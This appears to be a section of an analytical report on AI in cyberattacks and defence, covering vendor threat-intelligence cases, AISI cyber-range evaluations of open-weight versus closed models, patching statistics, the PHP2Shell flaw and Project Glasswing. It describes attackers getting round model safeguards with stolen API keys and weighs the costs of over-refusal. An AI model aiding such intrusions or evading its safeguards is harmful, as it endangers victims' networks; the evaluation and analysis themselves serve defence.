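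Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, reports that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. But the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, still describes productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* gives the example of an Iranian state group that used AI models to search for official email addresses, which it could have done more slowly with a search engine.

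Mandiant, the Google company that investigates break-ins for their victims, spent more than 500,000 hours on this work in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". The vast majority of successful intrusions still came from ordinary failures by people and systems. In 32 per cent of cases, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, and in 11 per cent by deceiving staff by phone.

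Mandiant's investigators mostly see what an attacker leaves on the victim's network, so they might never know if a model helped write the exploit on the attacker's computer. Even so, Kutscher's judgement suggests that AI safeguards made little difference to the number of breaches in 2025, because most attackers could have succeeded without AI.

### Larger operations in 2026

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many organisations at once, but Google may have prevented the attack by finding the exploit and alerting the software's maker. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of language models. The exploit worked only with a valid username and password, which the criminals would also have needed to steal.

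Google was highly confident that the criminals had used an AI model, but did not think it was Gemini and did not name another. The case is therefore good evidence that criminals can find zero-days with AI, but it doesn't indicate whether they needed an unrestricted model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more information about which models attackers used. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cyber cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

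| Attackers | Targets | What they did with Claude's help |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Automated much of a spying campaign, from preparing attacks to sorting stolen data |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | An airline, an energy company, software suppliers and others | Stole data to demand ransoms, in one case within hours of getting in |
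| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched for unknown flaws around the clock, with more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations, including parties, news media and think tanks | Got inside at least 14 and built a website that exposed people's personal data |

Anthropic says that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators. The attacks were mostly familiar, relying on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive messages. Claude saved labour, so one person could attack dozens of victims at once. The Chinese-speaking group also used it to find unreported vulnerabilities in security products, which goes beyond saving labour.

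Microsoft described one of the espionage group's methods in July 2026, which gives Anthropic's account of the campaign some outside support. Only Anthropic could see what Claude contributed. Anthropic benefits from making its models sound powerful, but it also had to admit they had helped Russian spies, so the basic facts are probably right.

Anthropic also examined a larger group of attackers, consisting of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent over the period, according to AI Productivity.

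That rise may partly reflect better detection. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and analysed only those with enough detail to assess. Investigators are likely to have more detail on attackers who did more. The proportions among all attackers, including those Anthropic didn't catch or couldn't assess, could be quite different.

### What stopped them

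Attackers can sometimes evade safeguards, and those in the table got guarded models to do a lot of work for them. In most of these cases Anthropic stopped the attackers by finding and banning their accounts, often after they had done serious damage. The activist's campaign ran for a month. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates spent about three weeks attacking other organisations through an earlier victim's account.

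That affiliate had stolen the victim's API key, a code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Several of the groups also stole API keys. Stolen keys are a particular problem for account checks, because the company sees a legitimate customer whose identity may be genuine.

Attackers may steal access to Claude for reasons other than thinking it is better than anything they can download. Anthropic gives three: the thief can sell the stolen key, the victim pays for the computing, and the attack appears to come from someone else. Any of these could motivate a theft even if an open-weight model would do the job equally well.

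Another case is stronger evidence that attackers want the best closed models. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed. The group could easily have downloaded an open-weight model, so it presumably expected the unreleased one to be better enough to justify the effort. In this case, withholding the model kept it from criminals who were trying to get it.

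Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and mentions their stronger safeguards. This fits the argument for safeguards, but there are other explanations. Fable 5 came out only in June 2026 and was then suspended for a time, so attackers could have misused it for less than three of the nine months. Mythos was never open to the public. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

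Unlike refusals, bans and monitoring let an AI company study attacks run through its servers and warn the victims, as Anthropic did. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine has no account to lose and leaves no record with an AI company. If stricter refusals lead attackers to switch to open-weight models, defenders may lose a source of warnings.

### What threat intelligence misses

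These reports contradict the claim that attackers use only unrestricted models, but they can't show what most attackers use. Anthropic sees people who use Claude and Google sees people who use Gemini, so neither would expect to find someone who uses only a private copy of GLM-5.2. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that threat actors may use different models at different points in an operation, so a company may see only part of what a known attacker does.

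Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the ones in its September report are notable and novel examples rather than typical misuse. Published cases also exclude intrusions that nobody detected and people who gave up after a refusal.

These gaps make trends hard to interpret. If capable attackers gradually moved from Claude to open-weight models, Anthropic would find fewer serious cases, just as it would if its safeguards had become more effective. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know which models attackers used in break-ins that no AI company noticed, and they can rarely find that out.

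### How researchers measure the lag

Tests of the models avoid this problem because they show what an attacker could do, whether or not anyone has caught one doing it. Researchers give closed and open-weight models the same hacking tasks, find the most recent closed model that performs about as well as the best open-weight one, and count the months between their releases.

AISI uses two kinds of test. One is a set of narrow tasks that each measure a specific skill, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a program does. The easiest tasks are suitable for someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security, and the hardest for an expert with at least ten years' experience. AISI used 70 of these tasks to estimate the lag, and gave each model five attempts at each task.

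A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out an entire attack by itself. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It has no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

The table compares open-weight models with the closed models they matched.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
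|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | the best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer AISI ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4–5 months |

The DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 results come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. DeepSeek did worse on The Last Ones than on the narrow tasks, and fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. A model may also stall in a range because it loses track of a long job, even if it has the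 security skills for the next step.

Researchers usually run the closed models in these tests with safeguards off, to measure their full ability. The public versions would do less. A five-month lag therefore means that attackers can do today with a downloaded model what they could have done five months ago with an unguarded closed model, if they had been able to get one.

### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

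Two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI show how quickly open-weight models improved in the second half of 2026. AISI tested one of them, Kimi K3, in July together with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The first model of any kind to finish it was Claude Mythos Preview, in April.

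By that measure the lag was only about three months, but the best closed models finished in six or seven attempts out of ten. How much this difference in reliability matters depends on the attacker. A spy targeting one particular ministry needs a reliable tool because a failed attempt may alert the target, while a criminal who will take any victim can try elsewhere. If Kimi K3 had the same success rate against 100 real networks as weak as the simulated one, about ten attacks would succeed.

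Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. CAISI tested it on 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models wrote this kind of exploit for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average, and Kimi K3 for none. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of its long attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model had managed at the end of 2025. But Kimi K3 solved none of the problems that involved open-ended research on real software.

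Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. One range, Doing Life, has patched machines and real-time antivirus software. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

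Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The result still shows that an open-weight model can sometimes break into a simulated network that follows basic security advice. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports a cost of about $42 per successful run. AISI had to disable safeguards on Mythos 5, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as released without refusing anything.

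Neither model could finish Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which has no planted route for an attacker, so the models had to find their own. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that OpenAI's two newer models, with their safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run. Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with June's best closed models, but by then OpenAI's newer models were well ahead of those.

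### Is the lag shrinking?

AISI put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025 and at four to seven in July 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had given a similar estimate of five to seven months in June. In December AISI said the gap had "broadly held", so the lag seems to have shrunk between 2025 and mid-2026 and then levelled off.

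Based on Epoch AI's figures, open-weight models appear to be further behind at hacking than in general ability. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index, while Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. The estimates cover different models and periods, so timing could explain part of the difference.

The lag on the day an open-weight model comes out is also a best case for attackers, because it grows as closed models improve. Next spring, Kimi K3.1 Pro will still be at the level of June's closed models, and attackers who want something better must wait for the next strong open-weight release.

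Months are an awkward unit when models improve this fast. AISI also measures a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, judged by how long they would take a human expert. For the best models, the length they could handle with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to an AISI estimate that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. At that rate,

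ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag in months / 4.7)

With a lag of four months, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can, and with a lag of seven months, about 2.8 times as long. If progress has since sped up, as the performance of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggested in April, the gap in ability could be growing even while the lag in months stays the same. This would explain how open-weight models can be only a few months behind the strongest closed models and still be "significantly less capable", as CAISI said of GLM-5.2.

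### What the lag means for attackers and defenders

Unless attackers steal a restricted model, they must wait roughly the length of the lag to get an equivalent one. AISI describes this interval as time for defenders to prepare. Landolt and colleagues found that a 24-week early-access window worked best in their game. That is about five and a half months, roughly the middle of AISI's range, so the window could end at about the time attackers get an equivalent model anyway.

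A long lag makes withholding more worthwhile, provided defenders use the time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. If the hospital needs a year to replace an old system, a five-month lag will be too short, though it may give the system's maker enough time to write a patch.

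Over-refusal is harder to justify when open-weight models catch up quickly. In June 2026 no open-weight model could match Mythos 5 at attacking networks, but by December Kimi K3.1 Pro could do much of the same work. A filter that is reasonable when a model comes out can therefore be hard to defend six months later.

This applies task by task, and the tests do not cover every task. AISI's December results cover attacks on networks, so they don't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has also caught up at writing exploits for well-protected software such as Chrome, where Kimi K3 was far behind in July. A developer has a much better case for blocking that kind of exploit work, or anything at the level of Zero Energy, than for blocking analysis of simple malware.

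Attackers may also find the best open-weight models inconvenient to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a version compressed to four bits per parameter needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory. Few small gangs own such hardware, though they could rent it or pay a company that hosts the model. The cost is unlikely to deter them. At the prices AISI gave in July, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

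The lag hardly matters for much crime. The attackers in Anthropic's report used Haiku and Sonnet as well as the more capable Opus. Android malware that the security company ESET first identified, and Google later analysed, relied on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Attackers who mainly need help with scripts, deceptive messages or stolen data can already get it from models that anyone can download. Safeguards on the newest models will not hinder them much, unless those models would let them attempt something more ambitious.

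Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, argued that even Mythos-level hacking ability did less harm than people feared. In a post from early October 2026, he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached that level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed later in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

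His best point is that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, and the attacker still has to deliver it to a victim and use the access. But a month is a short time to look for harm, especially from intrusions that victims may not have noticed yet. GLM-5.3 may also be slightly less capable than Mythos Preview, since Barry estimates that it matches the closed models of about February or March.

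A bigger problem with the comparison to April is that selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws for months by the time GLM-5.3 came out. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before defenders made any of those fixes. A quiet September could therefore mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that withholding the model had given defenders enough time.

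## Exploitation and patching data: where the time goes

Withholding a model helps defenders only if they use the extra time to find flaws and to write and install patches. Security companies, which have measured parts of this work for years, found that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws on average about a week before a patch was released, and that a typical organisation took about six weeks to finish installing one. Most of the change in attackers' timing came before AI models were any good at hacking. Safeguards also hardly affect how long organisations take to install patches, which is the longest regular delay for defenders.

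### How an average becomes negative

Google and Mandiant measure time-to-exploit from the day of the patch, so a negative number means exploitation came before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average as 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), published on a personal site, gives the figures for the years between 2018 and 2024.

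| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---:|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The average is a mean, so a few extreme values can move it a long way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers first exploit eight flaws 15 days after the patch and two zero-days 95 days before it. The mean is

(8 × 15 − 2 × 95) / 10 = −7 days

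even though attackers got to eight of the ten flaws only after a patch existed. Zero-days are the only flaws that contribute negative numbers. The mean therefore drops below zero when attackers use enough of them, or use them for long enough before the patch.

How long a zero-day lasts also depends on defenders. If a software maker takes three months instead of one to notice and fix a flaw that attackers are already using, the figure for that flaw falls by two months, even though the attackers are no faster. The figure also falls when investigators trace an attack back to an earlier date. Kutscher connects the trend with spies who target routers and virtual private network devices. These devices usually lack the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers, so attackers can use a flaw in one for a long time before anyone notices.

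A zero-day stays useful to attackers after the patch comes out. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and that three more did afterwards. The flaw counts as a negative number in Mandiant's average, but prompt patching would still have protected the later victims.

A count gives a better idea of how common early exploitation is. The security data company VulnCheck keeps a list of exploited flaws that is longer than the US government's KEV catalogue. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96 per cent of them on or before the day the flaw's entry appeared in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, up from 23.6 per cent in 2024. The CVE publication date is only a rough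 guide to when defenders could have known about a flaw, because some flaws also appear in public advisories, as VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

### More flaws, about the same number of repairs

The best-known figures on patching come from a yearly study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) report the main changes in the latest edition, which covers November 2024 to October 2025.

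| | Previous edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Breaches that began with exploitation of a vulnerability | 20% | 31% |
| Breaches that began with abuse of passwords or other credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Median time-to-patch | 32 days | 43 days |
| KEV flaws that organisations had fully fixed | 38% | 26% |

Exploitation ranked first for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's study. Mandiant, which investigates a different set of break-ins, had already ranked it first for six years in a row, so its rise to first in Verizon's study does not mark a new kind of attack.

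Organisations seem to have fixed about as many critical flaws as before, even though the share they fixed fell from 38 to 26 per cent, because Verizon also found that they had about 50 per cent more to fix. An organisation that had 100 such flaws in the earlier period and fixed 38 per cent of them would have fixed 38. If it then had 150 and fixed 26 per cent, it would have fixed 39. This estimate is rough because the percentages combine some 13,000 organisations that run different software. The organisations resemble the overloaded team in the queue models, which makes the same number of repairs however many flaws arrive.

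The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes the same problem among software makers. Reports of flaws have multiplied but the capacity to fix them has not grown, and the backlog has forced the closure of some programmes that invite reports, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Tenable, which supplied data for the Verizon study, found in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that more than half of the affected machines still had the KEV flaws in nearly every category of product, and that development tools were the worst.

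Other measurements also show that repair is slow, but not that it has recently become slower. According to xm4ch1ne, the testing company Edgescan has reported an average repair time of 48 to 76 days for serious web application flaws every year since 2019, with about 55 days for 2025. xm4ch1ne plots these times beside Mandiant's series and concludes that attackers have had the advantage since the two lines crossed in about 2020.

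The figures show that organisations often install a patch long after a determined attacker could have used the flaw. The gap between the lines is not an observed period of danger, though, because Mandiant's series covers flaws that attackers exploited, while Edgescan's covers serious flaws in general, most of which nobody ever attacks. Subtracting Mandiant's −7 from Verizon's 43 to get 50 days of exposure would also mix a mean with a median.

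### What AI can explain so far

Verizon's data end in October 2025, six months before Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, so the data cannot show how the strongest models affected exploitation or patching. The data also don't record whether AI models refused requests, so they contain no evidence about safeguards.

Weaker models might have contributed to the rise in exploitation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Verizon thought the rise could mean attackers were already using AI to find and exploit more flaws. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) says the researchers put more of the blame on organisations' growing inability to keep up with patching. Both explanations could be true, but the second is supported by figures.

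The drop in Mandiant's series is even harder to attribute to AI. The average fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023, three years before any model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

If AI were making exploitation much faster, the effect should begin to appear in 2026. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which sounds like a large acceleration. The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) give these percentages:

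| First known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years after | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| More than 2 years after | 25.8% | 18.6% |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited before publication or within a month after it hardly changed, from 38.0 per cent in 2025 to 38.6 per cent in 2026. Within this group, attackers exploited fewer flaws before publication and more after it. The median fell largely because the list had a smaller share of very old flaws and a larger share from the previous year.

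The number of published flaws rose 45 per cent compared with the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10 per cent. Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI and confirmed that 14 (1.3 per cent) had been exploited, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) gives a more worrying picture of 2025. The number of serious, newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The median time from publication to inclusion in the KEV catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA runs, fell from 8.5 days to 5. VulnCheck's delays are much longer, mainly because its list includes flaws of any age. Rapid7's figure is therefore more useful to an administrator deciding how fast to install this week's urgent patch. CISA now recommends patching within as little as three days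 when the risk is highest.

Garrity concludes that better models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The figures are consistent with that, but evidence of exploitation often surfaces months later, so the count for early 2026 will grow. Steady exploitation could also mean that restricting the strongest models worked, as with Lambert's quiet September.

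The number of reported flaws is still rising. Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 high-severity and critical flaws disclosed in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier. AI has so far given most organisations more patches to apply.

### PHP2Shell

About 70 per cent of websites run on PHP, a programming language. In October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a web server. The case shows how long each step can take when AI finds a flaw in software that almost everyone uses.

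The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that in 2024 a developer working on a different repair noticed the first signs of a fault in the way PHP handles memory. Nobody found a way to exploit it. Every possible repair risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's main developers, calls this a structural failure.

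On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later it reported a working exploit based on a fault that had gone unrepaired for two years. OpenAI independently reported the same fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August, so three groups had reported on it within two weeks. Such rediscovery makes it dangerous to leave a flaw unrepaired, although all three groups were examining PHP with powerful tools at the same time.

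The repair took another 71 days, with several people working on it full time and eventually through weekends. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, explained that the same mistake could occur in many places in the code, and missing one would have meant another release. The developers publish only source code, so the makers of Linux systems such as Debian and Red Hat and the suppliers of ready-made software images had to package the fix before most users could install it. Meanwhile, firewall companies prepared rules to protect sites whose owners were slow to update.

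This work depended on secrecy, which broke down just before the work was finished. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit, and copies kept spreading after the firm deleted it (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The developers brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, but could not release the patches immediately because distributors were still packaging them.

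Chainguard, a company that supplies secured software images, published images containing the fix more than six hours before everyone else. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of exploits justified the early release, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that the reports do not hold up. Chainguard's customers could patch sooner, but attackers could study the fix while other users had nothing to install. Attackers who already had an exploit gained nothing from the images, so the early release mainly helped those who did not. Dusch warned that people can turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before.

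Poireault (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt on 17 October, four days before the patches. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently.

Many administrators were unprepared when the patches came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had arrived. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Greig cites a survey that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses. At least 758,000 showed versions that no longer receive updates, and only 85,000 showed the newest pre-emergency versions. Cisco Talos estimated that about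 half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

### What the attackers managed

Mass attack attempts began shortly after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). By the morning of 26 October, a Dutch research group had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Few seem to have worked. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, which he had set up to make the attack easier. Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws.

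Two days later, Corvin (2026) published a more serious report, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, which described attacks by China-linked hackers on targets in four countries. The hackers compromised 24 firewalls and broke into a network with ties to the US government. Skilled attackers therefore appear to have used PHP2Shell successfully against selected targets, but the mass break-ins that many people expected had not happened by the end of October.

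The time-to-exploit for PHP2Shell depends on what counts as exploitation. It is −4 days if Amazon's recorded attempt counts. If only a confirmed success counts, it could be as long as 5 days, since SC Media UK reported the break-ins on Karimi's decoys on day 5. Mandiant's average combines many flaws whose dates of first exploitation may be just as uncertain.

Whittaker credits the lack of mass break-ins partly to the secrecy, which held for most of the ten weeks, and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The security firm Trail of Bits built an exploit but kept it private. Its chief executive says it works reliably on ordinary servers. Exploiting the flaws was evidently possible for a capable team but too hard for most attackers in those first days.

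Supporters of safeguards would hope for this, since the best open-weight model of July had also failed the hardest exploit-writing tests. But no public account shows which models the attackers tried, or whether any refused. Attackers had an easier time with an earlier flaw. When WordPress, a popular system for building websites, patched a critical vulnerability in July 2026, exploitation activity began within hours, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026).

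Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted. The expected wave of attacks did not come, but this is weak evidence of an overreaction, because taking sites offline and patching early left attackers fewer targets.

### The two clocks, stage by stage

The delays in these cases and surveys fall into four stages. Attackers need to complete only the first two, and they can skip the first if someone else publishes the flaw.

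| Stage | What automation has changed | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Calif's AI-assisted audit produced a working PHP attack within 12 days, after two years in which nobody had found one | People have to separate real reports from false ones |
| Working exploit | Mythos Preview turned published flaws into exploits within hours in controlled tests | Making an exploit reliable on many differently configured systems |
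| Patch written | AI helps PHP's developers check reports and group those with the same cause | Choosing between flawed repairs, finding every instance of a mistake, and packaging the result |
| Patch installed | Firewall rules can protect some sites before they update | Finding the affected machines, testing the update, scheduling downtime and replacing unsupported versions |

Automation has helped most with discovery, but it has also produced a lot of waste. PHP's security team published 15 flaws between July and October and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025 and attributes much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which does not work. Dusch found that several of the PHP exploits people showed off on social media worked only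 against a specially modified copy of the software.

A patch can be quick to write when the repair is simple. In April 2026 the maker of cPanel, a tool for managing web servers, released a fix for a login flaw about 28 hours after confirming the report, according to cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026). It later reported that over 98 per cent of servers worldwide were running an updated version. This shows that nearly all servers can be updated, although cPanel had an obvious reason to publicise a good result. cPanel also supplies its own updates, whereas a PHP fix has to pass through several organisations before it reaches a server.

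### How much of the delay could come from refusals?

Nobody has shown that a refusal delayed a patch by weeks. The refusals at Hugging Face would have delayed even an unprepared company by only days, and verified access also takes days to get. If refusals added three days to the repair of an ordinary flaw, the median time-to-patch would rise from 43 days to 46. Removing every safeguard would still leave 43 days, which come mostly from a long list of patches and the work of installing them.

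Comparing averages can understate the harm, though, because a three-day delay matters more at some stages than at others. A software maker that finishes a patch three days late exposes every customer, whereas a company that installs one three days late exposes only itself. If refusals had added three days to the 71 that PHP's developers needed, the fix would have been further from ready when the leak happened.

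Faster installation also can't protect anyone from a zero-day before its patch exists. Attackers exploited about a quarter of the flaws on VulnCheck's 2026 list on or before the day the flaw was published, and in those cases defenders would have needed to find the flaw sooner. Safeguards that restrict the search for vulnerabilities could harm defenders more in these cases than one would expect from the 43-day median, unless they slow attackers at least as much as defenders.

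A model that refuses to write exploits could delay a patch by far more than three days if the software's developers won't act without proof that an attacker can use the flaw. PHP's developers knew about the underlying flaw in 2024 but put off a decision for two years, partly because nobody had shown that an attacker could use it. When Calif's working exploit arrived, they made the repair their top priority that same day.

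In this case the researchers got their exploit, and the public accounts mention no refusals. The Foundation had also scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it says the alarm began with Calif's report, so access to a strong model was apparently not enough without people who knew how to use it.

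## Project Glasswing: what a head start for defenders achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders the kind of head start that Commey and Landolt et al. had only modelled, by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing. The programme is the closest thing so far to a trial of giving defenders a strong model first, though Anthropic did not design it as an experiment.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners: the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the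 model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Project Glasswing aimed to find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By one measure this happened sooner, since in July the open-weight Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack once.

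Anthropic also announced on 2 June that it was adding about 150 organisations, for a total of about 200. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members this way gives some protection to defenders outside the group, because a hospital that never joined still benefits when its software supplier fixes a flaw, provided the hospital installs the patch.

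### From suspected flaw to patch

Anthropic published a progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), on 22 May. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software, where outsiders can't check the count. Anthropic gave much more detail about open-source software, but it did much of the scanning of that software itself, as SecurityWeek pointed out. The open-source figures therefore reflect Anthropic's own work more than what its partners did with early access.

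Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview.

| Open-source findings, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---:|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

Six independent security firms did nearly all the checking, reproducing each flaw and reassessing its severity. About 91 per cent of the flaws they checked were real, but 493 of the real ones were less serious than Mythos Preview had estimated. Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws would prove to be high or critical in severity, which assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones.

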